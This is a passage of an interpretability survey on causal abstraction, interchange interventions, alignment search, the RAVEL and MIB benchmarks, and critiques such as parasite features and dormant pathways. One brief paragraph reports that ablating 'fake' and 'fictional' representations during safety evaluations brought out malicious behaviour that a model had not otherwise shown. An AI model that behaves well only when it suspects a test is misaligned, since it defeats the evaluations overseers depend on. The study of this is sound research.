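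Pairs are much easier to check than all possible groups, but they aren't always enough. If a network takes a majority vote over five copies of x, corrupting any two has no effect, and only corrupting at least three at once reveals that the network uses them. GPT-2's circuit is also an unusually favourable case because its heads fall into groups with distinct functions, which Wang and colleagues had already identified. Vaidvanathan and colleagues caution that when a function is spread over many components, an interaction between two of them mixes several relationships and is hard to interpret.

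## The replacement criterion: swapping the representation changes the output as predicted

The effects measured in GPT-2's circuit show how much each head matters, but Wang and colleagues had to find out separately what each head does. The replacement criterion also tests a representation's function. A researcher writes down an algorithm that could solve the task and claims that some part of the activations plays the role of one of its variables. If the claim is correct, replacing that part with its value on another input will change the network's output in the same way that changing the variable changes the algorithm's output.

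### Causal abstraction

The theory behind this criterion treats both the network and the algorithm as causal models. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, define a causal model as a set of variables, each with a mechanism that computes its value from the values of other variables. A network has a variable for every neuron, whereas the algorithm may have only three or four. Let L be the network, H the algorithm, i an intervention on the network, and τ the translation from the network's values to the algorithm's. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if, for every input x and every intervention i that has a translation,

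τ(L_i(x)) = H_τ(i)(τ(x)).

The replacement criterion compares the results of two procedures. The first is to intervene on the network, run it and translate the result into the algorithm's terms. The second is to translate the input and the intervention first, then run the algorithm. Li and colleagues' diagram for world models has the same form, but the replacement criterion also requires the results to match when one intervenes on the network, so a copy of a variable that the network doesn't use fails the criterion.

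Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues treat several other methods as special cases of this theory. Causal mediation analysis, for instance, tests an algorithm in which three variables, the input, the mediator and the output, form a chain. Algorithms with more variables make more specific predictions.

*MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), uses an algorithm for multiple-choice questions that first finds the position of the correct option and then looks up the letter at that position. Suppose one question has options A, B, C and D, with D correct, and another has options W, X, Y and Z, with X correct. If we run the network on the first question but give it the second question's *position*, the algorithm predicts B, the second letter in the first question. If we give it the second question's *letter*, the algorithm predicts X. An indirect effect measured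 as movement from D towards X would miss the position variable, because swapping it produces B.

### Interchange interventions and their accuracy

An interchange intervention uses activation patching to test whether a network implements an algorithm. The experimenter runs the network on a base input, but replaces the activations that supposedly represent a variable in the algorithm with those from a run on a source input. The experimenter then makes the same swap in the algorithm and compares the two outputs. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of base–source pairs on which the outputs agree.

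The three-unit network has hidden units (x, 0, x) and output 2·h2 + h3. The hypothesis is that h3 plays the role of V in an algorithm that stores the input in a variable V and outputs V. The base input is −1 and the source input is +1.

1. On the source, the hidden units are (1, 0, 1), so the recorded value of h3 is 1.
2. On the base, they are (−1, 0, −1). Swapping in the recorded value gives (−1, 0, 1).
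3. The network's output is 2·0 + 1 = 1.
4. In the algorithm, V changes from −1 to 1, so its output is also 1.

The table shows the outputs for all four pairs.

| Base | Source | Algorithm | After swapping h1 | After swapping h2 | After swapping h3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
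| Accuracy | | | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Only h3 meets the criterion. But h1 and h2 still score 50%, because on half of the pairs the swap shouldn't change the output. An accuracy is therefore hard to interpret unless we know what a useless representation would score on the same pairs.

### Variables that don't line up with neurons

Early work on causal abstraction matched each variable of the algorithm with its own group of neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show how this can fail even in a network with two hidden neurons. The network computes whether two statements p and q are both true, with 1 for true and 0 for false:

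h1 = 0.94p − 0.34q
h2 = 0.34p + 0.94q
output = h1 + h2 − 1.8, where a positive number means "true".

The weights 0.94 and 0.34 are the cosine and sine of 20°, so the hidden layer is the input rotated by 20°. The obvious algorithm has one variable for p and another for q. Suppose h1 represents p. On the base input (p false, q true), the hidden units are (−0.34, 0.94). On the source input (both true), they are (0.60, 1.28). Replacing the base's h1 with the source's gives (0.60, 0.94) and an output of −0.26, which means "false". The algorithm predicts "true", since p is now true and q already was. Swapping h2 instead wouldn't help, because both neurons mix p and q.

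The network represents p, but no single neuron represents it alone. If we rotate the hidden layer back by 20°, the first coordinate is p and the second is q, so the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1). Replacing the base's first coordinate with the source's gives (1, 1), which is (0.60, 1.28) in neuron activations, and the output is 0.08, or "true".

### Distributed alignment search

In a large network, nobody knows the right rotation in advance. Geiger, Wu and colleagues' method, distributed alignment search, learns it from the results of swaps. One chooses an algorithm, one of its variables, a place in the network such as a token at some layer, and a number k of coordinates for the variable to occupy. The search then goes as follows:

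1. Start with a random rotation of the activations.
2. Run the network on a base and a source, and rotate both activations.
3. Copy the first k rotated coordinates from the source to the base, rotate the result back, and let the network finish its run.
4. Swap the variable in the algorithm to find the output the network should have given.
5. Measure how far the network's output is from this target, and adjust the rotation slightly to reduce the error.
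6. Repeat with many pairs, then measure the accuracy of the swaps, preferably on new pairs.

The network's own weights stay fixed throughout. If R is the matrix whose k rows are the learned directions, all of length 1 and at right angles to each other, the altered activation is

h′ = h_base + Rᵀ(R h_source − R h_base).

This swap replaces the base's component along a direction with the source's, whereas ablation only removes it. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the method as a form of activation patching in a transformed basis.

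The method can find variables spread over many neurons because each rotated coordinate is a weighted sum of all the neurons at the chosen place. One swap can change thousands of neurons slightly, and a single neuron can contribute to several variables. Improving the rotation step by step also avoids testing every group of neurons. The researcher still has to choose the layer, the token and the number of coordinates, k, although a later version in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) learns k as well.

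Geiger, Wu and colleagues first tried the search on a small network that receives two pairs of objects and decides whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. The natural algorithm compares the objects within each pair and then compares the results. At the first layer, the search found subspaces for the two within-pair comparisons with 100% accuracy, while the best match using whole neurons reached 73%. These accuracies were measured on the input pairs used to train the rotation, so they may be slightly too high, but the difference shows how much one can miss by swapping only whole neurons.

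They then tested whether the subspace for "the first pair is the same" represented sameness or just contained the objects themselves, from which later layers could work out the answer. A second search, for the first object's identity within that subspace, did no better than chance (about 51%), so the network seems to represent the comparison itself.

The same check had a different result for BERT. The task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs by a single word, as "A man is talking to someone in a car" follows from the same sentence with "taxi". The search found subspaces for whether the sentences contain a negation and whether one word entails the other, again with 100% accuracy. But the entailment subspace split almost perfectly into separate representations of the two words, with an accuracy of up to 98%. BERT appeared to represent the pair "taxi, car" but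 not yet the fact that a taxi is a car. The subspace could therefore stand in for the entailment variable with perfect accuracy even though the variable's name was a misleading description of what the subspace represented.

### The case for defining representations by their causal role

Geiger, Harding and Icard defend causal abstraction as an answer to the old philosophical question of what makes it true that a physical system carries out a particular computation. Early answers required only a mapping from the states of the system to the states of the computation. Hilary Putnam and John Searle objected that such mappings are too easy to find. If any mapping will do, a great many objects carry out a great many computations, and saying that an object carries out a particular one explains nothing.

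The three philosophers therefore require the mapping to preserve the effects of interventions. They say a network implements an algorithm if one can rewrite the network's variables in new coordinates without losing information, then group those coordinates so that the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the result. They think explaining a behaviour means finding what makes a difference to it and what would have happened if things had been different. An algorithm that passes their test gives such an explanation, often in terms people already use, such as "same shape".

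The replacement criterion implies an account of representation. A variable in the algorithm stands for "these two faces have the same expression" because of what sets its value and what its value affects, so anything that plays the same role in the network represents the same thing. It needn't be a neuron or a group of neurons. In some cases it is only a set of operations that put the network into the right state, rather than a region of the activation space.

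They illustrate how permissive this can be with a circuit for the task of comparing two pairs. The circuit computes the final answer directly from all four objects. A separate component, D1, records whether the first pair matches, but no other component uses it. Under a permissive enough re-expression, this circuit still implements the algorithm that compares each pair first. D1 serves as the first comparison, and the second comparison is whether D1 agrees with the final answer. But setting the first comparison to "different" then means changing D1 *and* rewriting the function that computes the answer. D1 is in the same position as h1 in the three-unit network, and it counts as a mediator only because the "swap" includes a change elsewhere in the circuit.

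Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that this circuit uses the algorithm in a minimal sense, which many people would deny, but they argue that the claim is a poor explanation. Good explanations help to predict behaviour on untested inputs. For example, a child who solves the task with shapes and faces by comparing each pair should also manage with arrows that point up or down, if she can tell them apart. Similarly, in one line of work they cite on networks, variables found with linear maps helped to predict how a model would do on unfamiliar versions of a task, such as judging whether a price in Turkish lira lies between two numbers.

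This is a reasonable reply, but it makes the conclusion depend less on the swap and more on the choice of coordinates. A flexible enough map can succeed without revealing the network's own pathway. The defence therefore works only if researchers use fairly simple maps, as Li and colleagues do, or test the variable on inputs unlike the ones they used to find it.

### RAVEL: changing one attribute and leaving the others alone

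A swap can also produce the predicted output while changing more than it should. If replacing the representation of a city's continent also changes the model's answer about the city's language, the representation isn't specific to continents. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark that measures this. It covers 3,552 cities, as well as Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, with at least four attributes for each type of entity.

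Suppose the base prompt is "Paris is in the continent of" and the source prompt mentions Tokyo. Replacing the base prompt's continent representation with the source prompt's should change the answer from "Europe" to "Asia". When the base prompt is "People in Paris speak", the same swap should leave the answer as "French". The *cause* score is the share of swaps that change the targeted attribute as predicted, and the *isolation* score is the share that leave another attribute unchanged. The overall score is their average.

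Huang and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B at the last token of each name. The table shows overall scores in per cent, first for held-out names and then for held-out prompt wordings.

| Method | New names | New wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping the whole activation | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Principal components (directions of greatest variation) | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Probe trained for erasure | 48.8 | 50.9 |
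| Learned selection of neurons | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| Distributed alignment search | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Alignment search trained on both scores | 60.1 | 65.6 |

The methods that learned from the results of swaps did best, as expected, since the benchmark consists of swaps. Ordinary alignment search is trained only to change the target attribute. Training it to preserve the other attributes as well raised its score by up to 8 points, so its original training objective was part of the problem. None of the five supervised methods could cleanly separate a city's country from its language, or its latitude from its longitude, possibly because the model itself does not represent them separately.

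Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025) later got higher scores in *HyperDAS*, where they trained a second network to read a description such as "the country of a city", choose which tokens to swap and construct a suitable subspace. On Llama 3 8B, their method averaged 84.7%, compared with 76.0% for alignment search trained on both scores. For cities, the cause score rose from 55.8% to 70.8% and the isolation score from 77.9% to 93.9%.

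But the best version usually took the source's value from the last token of a name and inserted it at the second-to-last token of the base's name. If a representation has a definite location, a method should read and write it at the same place. When Sun and colleagues trained a version that treated the two prompts alike, the average fell to 76.9%, barely above the older method. Much of the improvement may therefore come from controlling the output better rather than from identifying more accurately where the model stores the attribute.

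Sparse autoencoders have also improved on their first results. In October 2026, *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* reported a RAVEL score of 71.7% (69.8% for cause and 73.6% for isolation) for an autoencoder trained on activations from Gemma 2 2B. The model and setup differ from the original benchmark's, so it's unclear how much of the gain comes from better autoencoders.

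### MIB: looking for the variables of an algorithm

RAVEL tests attributes that a model recalls. *MIB* (April 2025) includes variables that a model would have to compute on the way to its answer. It tests for the position and letter in multiple-choice questions and for the carried 1 in two-digit addition. In one addition example, the base is 17 + 25, where 7 + 5 produces a carry, and the source is 30 + 47, which has none. If the model carries as people do on paper, swapping in the source's carry should make it answer 32 instead of 42.

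The table gives interchange intervention accuracies for Llama 3.1 8B, in per cent. The first number is the average over layers, and the number in brackets is for the best layer.

| Method | Position of the answer | Letter of the answer | Carried 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed alignment search | 77 (91) | 94 (100) | 54 (65) |
| Learned selection of neurons | 66 (73) | 86 (100) | 47 (58) |
| Learned selection of autoencoder features | 58 (65) | 80 (99) | 38 (55) |
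| Learned selection of principal components | 53 (74) | 65 (99) | 37 (56) |
| Swapping the whole activation | 46 (68) | 77 (100) | 35 (45) |

The perfect scores for the letter are weak evidence about any particular representation, since swapping the whole activation at the best layer does equally well. Position is the better test, because alignment search scores 23 points higher than swapping the whole activation at the best layer. This is good evidence that the model finds the position before it retrieves the letter, and that a limited part of the activation carries the position.

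Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than plain neurons. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues see this as a challenge to using autoencoders to find known variables. It is weaker evidence against autoencoders in general, because they learn their features without information about the algorithm, whereas alignment search builds its directions for the variable in question.

No method found a convincing representation of the carry. The model may add numbers in some other way, or it may encode the carry in a form that a rotation can't isolate. Low accuracy is evidence against the combination of an algorithm, a place in the network and a kind of map, so it doesn't by itself show which of the three is wrong.

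*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, November 2025) reports the results of an open competition on the benchmark. One team entered two methods for finding variables, both adding non-linear functions to alignment search. On *MIB*'s version of the RAVEL task, the simpler method raised the best accuracy in Llama 3.1 from 64% to 79% for a city's country and from 70% to 79% for its language. For the carry, it scored 53% on average, about the same as before. Arad and colleagues caution that researchers need more controls to make sure the variable is in the model and wasn't learned by the method itself.

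### Representations that a model can put into words

Alignment search chooses directions because swapping along them works. Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic found their directions differently in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). They started from a theory that many specialised processes in the brain run without our awareness, and that information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a shared workspace that many of these processes can read. They looked for something that plays a similar role in language models, and took no position on whether the models have experiences.

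For each layer, Gurnee and colleagues measured how a small change in the activation affects the final layer at the same token and at later ones, and averaged the result over 1,000 prompts. Combining this average with the matrix that turns final activations into scores for words gives one direction for every token in the vocabulary. Moving the activation along the direction for "France" makes the model more likely, on average, to say "France" at some point. For the swap, they measured how far an activation lies along the directions for two words, exchanged the two values and left the rest of the activation unchanged. Both values come from the same run, so this swap needs no source input.

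A swap tests mediation when the model must work out its answer from the concept. If the model has to name the capital of a country it hasn't mentioned, replacing "France" with "Italy" should change its answer from "Paris" to "Rome". It would be unsurprising if the swap only changed whether the model said "France" or "Italy", because the directions are defined by their influence on what the model says.

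Gurnee and colleagues conclude that models reason with these representations. When they suppressed the whole set, the model could still write fluently and understand its input, but it struggled with complex internal reasoning. The workspace therefore seems to mediate only some kinds of behaviour. This evidence comes from removing the whole set, so it doesn't show what any single concept mediates.

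During safety evaluations, representations of words such as "fake" and "fictional" were sometimes active, and ablating them could bring out malicious behaviour that the model had not otherwise shown. These representations therefore affected the model's behaviour, unlike the first section's hypothetical representation of a test, which the model did not use.

The other result began as a prediction that if a model reasons silently with things it might say, then changing what it would say if interrupted should also change how it acts without interruption. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles when someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour improved in uninterrupted conversations too, and concepts such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in its activations. Ablating these concepts largely undid the improvement. This strongly supports mediation, although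 the prediction is much looser than one from an explicit algorithm, which would specify the output for every swap.

The method finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, and in roughly the first third of the layers its readings are mostly noise. A concept it misses may still mediate the model's behaviour.

### Necessity and sufficiency in individual examples

*Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (Huang and Wang, 2026) extends the method to models that answer questions about images. It uses one set of directions for the part of the model that processes the image and another for the part that combines the image with the question and writes the answer. Both sets use the same vocabulary, so researchers can follow the concept "bicycle" from a patch of the image to the moment before the answer.

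Huang and Wang then changed concepts inside the model. This could redirect its answers to questions that take several steps of reasoning, and could affect several aspects of the reasoning at once. These results suggest that several later computations use the same representation, since we wouldn't expect a direction that only promoted one word to change different conclusions in the appropriate ways. The effects generally grew when each concept was represented by a larger set of related words. This may be because a single name captures only part of a concept, but a larger set also allows a larger change to the activation, so a fair test would compare the effects with those of equally large changes along unrelated directions.

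If swapping one concept's representation for another's changes the answer as predicted, the new concept was enough to change it, given everything else in that run. This doesn't show that the old concept was needed for the original answer, because another part of the activations might have led to the same answer. Establishing both requires two tests on each example. The representation is *necessary* for an answer if removing it makes the model lose the answer, and *sufficient* if inserting it into a run on another input produces the answer.

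The joint rate is the share of examples that pass both tests, and the two separate rates don't determine it. If 70% of examples pass the necessity test and 60% pass the sufficiency test, the joint rate could be anywhere from 30% to 60%. If it were 30%, the representation would, for most examples, be either a backup for another route or only one of several things the answer requires.

In the three-unit network, h3 passes both tests on every input. Each unit of the OR gate in the previous section is sufficient for an output of 1 but not necessary, and each unit of the AND gate is necessary but not sufficient. Every unit in both gates has a joint rate of zero, even though the two units in each gate together carry the whole effect. A high joint rate is therefore much better evidence for mediation than a low one is against it.

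## Whether a successful intervention reveals a pathway the network uses

A successful interchange intervention shows that putting the activations into a certain state makes the network give a certain output, but not that the network reaches that output in the same way without the intervention. How well the first claim supports the second depends on the alignment map, the invertible function that re-expresses the activations so that the candidate variable has its own coordinates. Distributed alignment search uses rotations, although the theory of causal abstraction allows any invertible function. A more flexible map can find variables that a rotation would miss, but it can also make an intervention succeed through a pathway that the network doesn't otherwise use.

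### Arbitrary maps can align any network with any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be any invertible function, one can align any network with any algorithm for the same task so that every swap between real inputs succeeds. Their theorem has five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could list them one after another. Texts meet this condition.
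- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
- At every layer, there are activations that lead to each possible output.
- The network is deep and wide enough to give each variable of the algorithm its own place, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

Most of these conditions are mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights almost certainly meets the second if its activations are exact real numbers. The third can fail in theory, because some language models can't produce every word in their vocabulary, but this seems rare in practice.

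The idea of the proof is easiest to see for one layer and one variable, V.

1. The inputs produce a countable set of activations, and there are uncountably many real numbers. The map can therefore give each activation a different value in every coordinate, so that any one coordinate is enough to identify the input.
2. One coordinate is reserved for V. After a swap, that coordinate identifies the source input and the other coordinates identify the base input. Together they determine what the algorithm would output.
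3. No input produces this mixture of coordinates, so the map is free to turn it back into any unused activation. Infinitely many activations lead to the output that the algorithm predicts, and the map picks one of them.

The map is in effect a lookup table with the right answer to every swap. It exists as long as the network's inputs remain distinguishable and every output is reachable. Sutter and colleagues call this an extreme form of overfitting, and note that the theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn such a map from limited data.

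To find out how much of this happens in practice, they replaced the rotation in alignment search with a reversible network, a non-linear network that can also be run backwards. The first task, which was also the original test of alignment search, was to compare two pairs of objects, using a network with three layers of 16 units. With rotations, accuracy for the within-pair comparisons fell substantially in the third layer, which would suggest that the comparisons are easier to find early in the network. With the reversible network, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer, so the difference disappeared. On a network with random weights, the most complex map still reached over 80%, where guessing would give about 50%.

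The second task was to identify indirect objects, as in the study of GPT-2's circuit. The hypothesised algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is named first or second. The algorithm then outputs the other name. Sutter and colleagues looked for this variable in the middle layer of Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The non-linear map reached 100% accuracy on models of every size with random weights. The two smallest models don't learn the task even with full training.

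A network that can't do a task can still pass a test of how it does the task, because the test measures only the outputs after a swap. Whenever the base and source are different sentences, the swap creates a new mixture of coordinates, which the map can send to an activation that produces the right name. The network's own errors occur in runs without a swap, which interchange intervention accuracy doesn't count. This is also why the experiment could succeed without the theorem's last assumption.

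The lookup table wasn't always easy to learn. Sutter and colleagues trained each map for the language models on a million swaps, and some barely improved until their accuracy suddenly jumped. The largest model had five versions that differed only in their random starting points, and even a non-linear map failed on one of them. In the comparison task, no map found a variable that simply stored the first object. A reversible network could fit 1,000 swaps of that variable with over 99% accuracy, but its accuracy never exceeded 55% on a training set of 1.28 million.

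The perfect scores on random language models also depended on using the same names in training and testing, although no sentence appeared in both. When Sutter and colleagues tested with different names, even complex maps failed on the random 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model, the non-linear map still scored perfectly and a linear one did reasonably well. The random model's score therefore seems to reflect what the map had memorised about particular names.

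### The non-linear representation dilemma

One response is to allow only linear maps, which gives sensible results in the 410-million-parameter Pythia model. The model begins to learn the indirect-object task around training step 3,000. A linear map's accuracy rose roughly in line with the model's own performance, while a sufficiently complex non-linear map had near-perfect accuracy throughout training and even before it began.

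Sutter and colleagues also trained networks to use known algorithms. The task was to compute (a and b) or (b and c), where a, b and c each record whether two objects match. One network learned to compute this as written, and another learned the equivalent b and (a or c). With a linear map, the correct algorithm scored 100% at the layer where they had placed its variables, and the wrong one scored about 75% in the first network and 65% in the second. With a non-linear map, both algorithms had nearly perfect scores in both networks.

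This is good evidence that a flexible map can hide the difference between a right and a wrong explanation. It is weaker evidence that linear maps find the right one, because training had put each variable into its own set of neurons, where a linear map was bound to find it. An ordinary network may store a variable in a form that no linear map can isolate. For example, some language models appear to represent numbers and days of the week along curves.

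Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss variables that the network uses, but if they allow any map, a successful intervention is no evidence that the network uses the variable. To compromise, they would have to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity, and there is no agreed way to do that. Suppose a linear map scores 80% and a small non-linear one scores 95%. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't determine whether the extra 15 points come from the network or from the map.

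Researchers who train probes have had the same problem for years, since a powerful enough probe can memorise a property instead of reading it from the representation. They have proposed measuring how well a probe learns arbitrary labels, or plotting its accuracy against its complexity, but haven't settled on a standard. Sutter and colleagues recommend choosing the map case by case. They are inclined to believe the indirect-object variable is linear in Pythia, but say they can't justify this formally. Even the linear map sometimes scored higher on the task than the model, so it may also have learned part of the task.

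### Parasite features

Linear maps can't contain a lookup table of this kind, but they can still connect unrelated parts of a network. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) describe how in *Parasite Features*. A discriminative direction separates inputs by some property, and a steering direction changes the output when the activation is moved along it. A map that joins the two can make the property appear to control the output, even if the network never uses it for that purpose. They call the result a parasite feature.

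They begin with a thought experiment about a language model that matches verbs to subjects correctly. Adding a neuron that records whether the subject is masculine or feminine, but has no outgoing connections, leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. Yet there is a direction in the new model's activations along which replacing the value for "man" with the value for "woman" changes the verb from "is" to "are".

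For example, let h = (gender, number). The gender coordinate is −2 for a man and +2 for a woman, and nothing downstream depends on it. The model continues with "is" if the number coordinate is negative and "are" if it is positive. The base is "The man next to the counter", with h = (−2, −1). The source is "The woman next to the counter", with h = (+2, −1). Both subjects are singular, so the model continues both with "is".

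1. Along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2, the base has the value −3/√2 and the source has the value 1/√2.
2. The difference is 4/√2. Moving the base that far along the diagonal adds 2 to each coordinate.
3. The altered activation is (0, +1), so the model continues with "are".

The opposite swap turns the woman's activation into (0, −3), which gives "is". Swapping two subjects of the same gender changes nothing. All these swaps fit the hypothesis that changing the subject's gender changes the verb's number, although the model contains no such rule. Swapping one coordinate at a time shows this. Swapping only gender gives (+2, −1), and the verb stays "is". Swapping only number has no effect because both subjects are singular.

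A rotation can do this only if the difference in gender is large enough. If the gender coordinates were −0.4 and +0.4, the same swap would give (0, −0.6), and the verb would stay singular. A general linear map can amplify the difference because it can read along one direction and write along another. For a single coordinate, the altered activation is

h′ = h_base + [r · (h_source − h_base)] w, with r · w = 1,

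where r is the direction the map reads and w the direction it writes. A rotation requires r = w. With r = (1, 0) and w = (1, 2.5), the difference of 0.8 in gender adds 0.8 to the gender coordinate and 2 to the number coordinate. The man's activation changes from (−0.4, −1) to (0.4, +1), and the verb becomes plural.

Sutter and colleagues prove that a linear map can do this whenever the two directions exist, are not parallel, and the activations form tight enough clusters along the discriminative direction. The amplification must be strong enough for a swap between clusters to change the output, but too weak for the small differences within a cluster to do so. They prove a similar theorem for rotations under stricter conditions, which require the gap between the clusters to be large compared with how far the activations extend in the steering direction.

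### Gender, verbs and the carried 1

Sutter and colleagues then looked for parasite features in real language models, using maps only slightly more flexible than a rotation. Each map rotates the activations, applies an invertible linear function to the first two coordinates and leaves the rest unchanged. They swapped the first coordinate and compared the results with those of an ordinary one-dimensional rotation.

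The first experiment tested the example about gender on Pythia 1B, a model that handles both gender and number agreement well. It used maps trained on 400 pairs of sentences, at the last token of the subject, to make masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. On 50 new pairs, the more flexible map had a strong effect across layers, while a rotation had a weaker and less consistent one.

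The same happened in Qwen2 1.5B. At the best layer, the flexible map raised the odds of the intended verb form about 17-fold, compared with 8-fold for a rotation. In GPT-2 Medium, both raised the odds 12- to 13-fold. Rotations may therefore be able to find parasite features in real models too, though Sutter and colleagues do not establish why GPT-2 Medium differs.

The model clearly doesn't use this feature, since it writes "the woman is" without intervention. Addition is a more serious case because the model could plausibly use a variable for the carried 1. The earlier benchmark found no convincing representation of the carry in Llama 3.1 8B, using rotations among other methods. Sutter and colleagues looked for it again, training their maps on 34,400 pairs of sums and testing them on 1,000 others. If the model uses a carry variable, swapping it between a sum with a carry and one without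 should change the answer by 10. The flexible map succeeded where a rotation had failed, a result that could be mistaken for proof that the model uses a carry variable.

Three further tests suggest otherwise. The first measured how the answers changed when activations were moved to points all over the two-dimensional plane that the map had found. Problems with a carry and problems without one formed two clusters along one diagonal, but both clusters lay in a region where the answer didn't change. Only moving along the other diagonal added 10 to the answer or subtracted 10 from it. In the same test on ordinary number agreement, singular and plural subjects each lay in the region that produced their own verb form, as one would expect if the direction that separates the inputs also drives the output.

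In the second test, removing the plane lowered the model's accuracy on addition from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random planes left it at 99.1% on average. The model hardly needs this plane to add. It may still need the carry, which it might also store elsewhere, and models can sometimes compensate for a missing component.

In the third test, the map was trained to make the carry add or subtract n instead of 10, for every n from 1 to 9. Every version was at least 96.6% accurate. But a model that adds correctly has no use for a variable that changes the answer by 7 when there is a carry. The method would therefore have succeeded whether or not the model uses a carry variable, so its success with 10 is not evidence that the model uses one. These tests don't rule one out either, since Llama may represent the carry non-linearly.

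### Dormant pathways

Swapping activations along a single direction can mislead even when the direction appears to carry the right property. Makelov and colleagues devised the three-unit network, with hidden units (x, 0, x) and output 2·h2 + h3, to show this.

If the base input is −1 and the source input is +1, a swap along (h1 + h2)/√2 changes the base's value in this direction from −1/√2 to 1/√2, which adds 1 to both h1 and h2. The hidden units change from (−1, 0, −1) to (0, 1, −1), and the output becomes 2·1 − 1 = +1, as it would if h3 had changed to +1. But h3 is still −1, its value for the base input. The swap took the difference between the two inputs from the disconnected unit h1 and changed the output through the dormant unit h2.

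This direction has an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%, the same as h3. It also passes the removal test, because ablating it turns (x, 0, x) into (x/2, −x/2, x), and the output becomes −x + x = 0 for every input. The direction is therefore both necessary and sufficient in the sense of the previous section, so even a perfect joint rate doesn't guarantee that the network normally uses the representation. But swapping h1 and h2 together gives (1, 0, −1), and the output stays at −1. The direction controls the output only when the intervention leaves the rest of the h1–h2 subspace fixed.

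Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 small. In the indirect-object circuit, the S-inhibition heads pass on whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening clause. At the last token, they used alignment search to find one direction for this position in the layer-8 MLP activations and another in the residual stream. They then swapped the activation along each direction between sentences that differed only in the order of the first two names.

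They also repeated the swap for each direction after removing the part of the direction that lies in the null space of later components. The null space consists of the directions that the later weights ignore, such as h1 in the small network. In the table, a 100% fall in the logit difference means that the model's average preference for the correct name has disappeared.

| What they swapped | Fall in logit difference | Answers flipped |
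|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction without its null-space part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction without its null-space part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Swapping the whole MLP activation slightly strengthened the model's preference for the correct name, but swapping one direction within it removed almost half of that preference. Removing the part of the direction that later weights ignore eliminated most of this effect. A direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect after the same removal, and swapping the whole residual stream activation also reduced the preference. Makelov and colleagues conclude that the MLP direction activates a dormant pathway, whereas the residual stream direction represents the position that the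 model uses.

They also relate the problem to fact editing, in which a small change to a layer's weights makes a model state a new fact. Others had found that these edits can work even in layers that don't seem to store the original fact. Swapping one direction has the same effect as such an edit, so the edit may also work by activating a dormant pathway.

### The reply: illusion or a fact about distributed representations

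Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, argue that these directions are not illusory. Their first argument is that the null-space test rejects h3, the unit that everyone agrees is the right answer. Only changes along (0, 2, 1) affect the output of the three-unit network. The part of h3's direction that lies along (0, 2, 1) is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and the rest is in the null space. Using only this part in the swap from −1 to +1 raises the output by 0.4 instead of 2. h3 therefore keeps only 20% of its effect, so the test counts it as an illusion.

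The same calculation gives 40% for the direction (h1 + h2)/√2, so the test ranks the suspicious direction above the good one. The result also depends on whether the remaining part is rescaled to length 1, as it is in Makelov and colleagues' code. Wu and colleagues say that rescaling would make the supposed illusion larger, but in the three-unit network it restores the full effect. After rescaling, the remaining part of both directions is (0, 2, 1)/√5, the only direction in the network that affects the output. The two inputs differ by 2/√5 along it, and each unit of movement changes the output by √5, so the output rises by 2. Neither version of the null-space test can tell the good direction from the suspicious one here. The test is more informative in GPT-2, where many directions affect later components.

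Wu and colleagues also argue that a network can implement the same algorithm in more than one way. One can describe the three-unit network with the coordinates a = (h1 + h2)/√2 and b = (h1 − h2)/√2. Its output is then

y = √2·a − √2·b + h3,

which on any real input is x − x + x. Two terms copy the input with a plus sign, and changing either one changes the output in the way the algorithm predicts. Nothing in linear algebra makes h1 and h2 a better pair of coordinates than a and b. On this view, the swap along a reveals something true about the network's causal structure.

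Wu and colleagues also object to the experiments. They see a direction that flips only 4.2% of the answers as a failure to find the variable, since the model gets over 90% right. The logit difference can also exaggerate small effects. If the model gives the correct name a probability of 0.505 and the swap lowers this to 0.5025, the difference falls by about half, but the answer stays the same. In the experiments on facts, Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each direction on the same pair of facts. This could confirm only the algorithm "give the source's answer", which doesn't explain how the model recalls facts.

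The two sides agree about most of the evidence. Wu and colleagues measured an accuracy of 70% for name position in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP, and neither side thinks GPT-2 stores name position in the MLP. Geiger also co-wrote the later conference version of Makelov and colleagues' paper, which says that swapping subspaces is not inherently unsuitable for interpretability and that the problem seems worst when researchers overfit to a small data set.

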